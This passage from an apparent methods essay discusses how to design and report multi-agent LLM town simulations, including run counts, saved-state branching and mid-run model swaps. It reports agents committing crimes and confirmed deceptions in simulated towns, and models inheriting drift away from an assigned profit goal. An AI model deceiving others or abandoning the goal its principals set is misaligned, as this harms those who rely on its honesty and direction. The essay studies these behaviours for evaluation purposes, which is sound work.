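The Gemini town had 500 more crimes than the Grok town. If totals typically varied by 400 between runs, confirming a difference of that size would take about ten runs per model. If they varied by 100, a handful would be enough, mostly to check that the variation was that small. Akkil and colleagues' unpublished repeat runs would show which figure is closer.

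A team that can afford only one run per model can reasonably stop there and publish a detailed case study, but the cost of a second run doesn't make the first stronger evidence about the model.

### Shorter and smaller towns

Stopping after seven days would cut the cost of a surviving town by about half. Akkil and colleagues' report that outcome labels were essentially fixed within the first week suggests that this would lose little. Their classifier's raw counts of violations suggest otherwise:

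| Town | After seven calendar dates | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 414 | 414 |
| Gemini | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 23 |
| Claude | 0 | 29 |

Every town changed its place in the ranking, partly because dead towns stop adding to their totals, and the raw counts are inflated. But all 29 of the Claude town's flags, including its 18 confirmed deceptions, came on or after the tenth date, so a one-week study would have found no crime or deception there.

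The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died out within a week, but a one-week run would probably have missed the seven deaths in the mixed town, which seem to have come near the end, when its crime curve levelled off. To learn whether early behaviour predicts the outcome, researchers would need to run many towns for the full length. They could work out a prediction rule from the first week of some towns and test it on the others.

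Smaller towns have fewer possible feuds and alliances, since ten agents form 45 pairs but five form only ten. With five agents, the 70% voting threshold would effectively become 80%, because four would have to agree. Half of the roles would also disappear. But neighbours' outcomes are often correlated, so two runs with five agents usually provide more information about a model than one run with ten. Small towns are good for trying many prompts before testing a few at full size.

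### Restarting from a saved state

Researchers can also save a town partway through a run and continue it several times from that point. The saved state has to include everything that could affect the next turn. *WhatIf* (2026), a tool for exploring simulated responses to policies, saves agents' positions, decisions, messages and prompt histories after every round, so users can branch from any round. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a similar snapshot for conversations, which also records the state of the tools and whose turn comes next. For Emergence World, the saved state would have to include credits, energy, diaries, unread messages, open votes and the hours left on any burning building.

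In *RippleCP* (2026), which tests when coding agents should save their work, a saved state took up only about 14 megabytes and could be restored in about ten seconds. The study compares pairs of branches that start from the same point, but it cannot fix the random seed, so the difference between two branches can change sign when the pair runs again. It repeats the unstable cases and keeps all the results, including those that disagree.

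Running 20 separate towns for 15 days each, five for each of four models, takes 300 town-days. Running one shared first week and continuing it 20 times for eight days takes only 167, but every result then depends on that week. If it includes an unusual feud, all 20 continuations inherit it. Running five different first weeks and continuing each once on every model would take 195 town-days and be much more informative. This design would show how each model continues an existing society, but it wouldn't show what kind of society each model builds from the start.

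### Swapping the model partway through

Continuing a saved town on a different model can separate the effect of the current model from the effect of the town's history. Suppose researchers save one Grok town and one Claude town after two days, then continue each on both models. These are invented numbers of crimes over the next two days:

| First two days | Continued on Grok | Continued on Claude |
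|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40 | 15 |
| Claude | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary comparison of the two towns would show only the 40-crime gap between the top-left and bottom-right cells. In the full table, using Grok instead of Claude adds 25 crimes after Grok's history and 10 after Claude's, an average of 17.5. Starting from Grok's history instead of Claude's adds 30 crimes if Grok takes over and 15 if Claude does, an average of 22.5. The two averages add up to the 40-crime gap.

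Because Grok's agents created their town's history, the 22.5 crimes are an indirect effect of the model. The separation is clearest soon after the swap, since the new model immediately starts adding its own history. Two of the four continuations keep the original model, but they should still be saved and restored like the others, in case restoring a town changes how its agents behave.

Swap experiments with single agents suggest that history can have a large effect. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had the goal of maximising profit in a 30-step simulation but drifted from it under pressure. Other models then took over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stuck to the goal when they ran the simulation from the start, mostly continued the drift after taking over. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Results for most models varied a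 lot between runs, and every model inherited the same 30 steps, so a different history might have produced a different ranking of the models.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, measured how far a model takes on the habits of the one it replaces. They swapped models a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through series of linked tasks, such as shopping for compatible products on a budget. If model Y takes over from model X, its shift is

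π = (*v*_X→Y − *v*_Y) / (*v*_X − *v*_Y)

where *v*_X and *v*_Y are the models' usual values for some habit and *v*_X→Y is Y's value after it inherits X's history. For example, if X usually writes search queries of ten words and Y of four, and Y writes seven after the swap, then π is 0.5, halfway to X's habit.

Choi and colleagues found that a small Qwen model scored about 35 points higher when it inherited a larger model's shopping history than when it used its own. This could be partly because the larger model had made better purchases, but the pattern remained, though weaker, when they compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The larger model also checked its work less often after inheriting the smaller one's history.

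The form of the history also mattered. Across three kinds of task, the small model averaged 28.6% after inheriting the larger model's full record but 14.7% after inheriting summaries of it. Emergence World's agents read a mixture of memories and summaries, so a swap there might carry over less than a swap with full transcripts would. Researchers have to keep the format the same for every model.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested all 81 combinations of nine models for the earlier turns of a conversation and nine for the later turns. Switches within the GPT-5 family had almost no effect, but a switch from one model to another could do harm even when the reverse switch did none, so a study of towns should run swaps in both directions. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which tested coding agents, adds a useful comparison in which the new model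 starts over instead of continuing. In a town, that would mean keeping the buildings and credits but erasing the agents' memories, to see whether grudges or poverty kept a feud going.

### What to report

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats any score without a measure of its variation as incomplete. Li and Tao add that when researchers show only a few selected runs, readers can easily miss how unstable the results are. Reporting is also one of the three stages in NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes. That draft is about benchmarks, so a study of simulated societies needs some extra items. Its report should include:

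- the main outcome, the planned comparisons and the date when the researchers fixed them
- the number of runs started, finished and discarded for each model, with reasons
- the result of every run, and the rule for choosing any run described in detail
- exact model versions, reasoning modes, temperatures and context limits
- the full prompts, the assignment of roles and any model names the agents saw
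- rejected tool calls and failed requests for each model
- error bars, with a note on whether they cover runs, prompts or both
- the total number of comparisons and the correction used
- the judges' model families, and how often they agreed with one another and with the records
- everything that stayed the same in all the towns, since the results may depend on it
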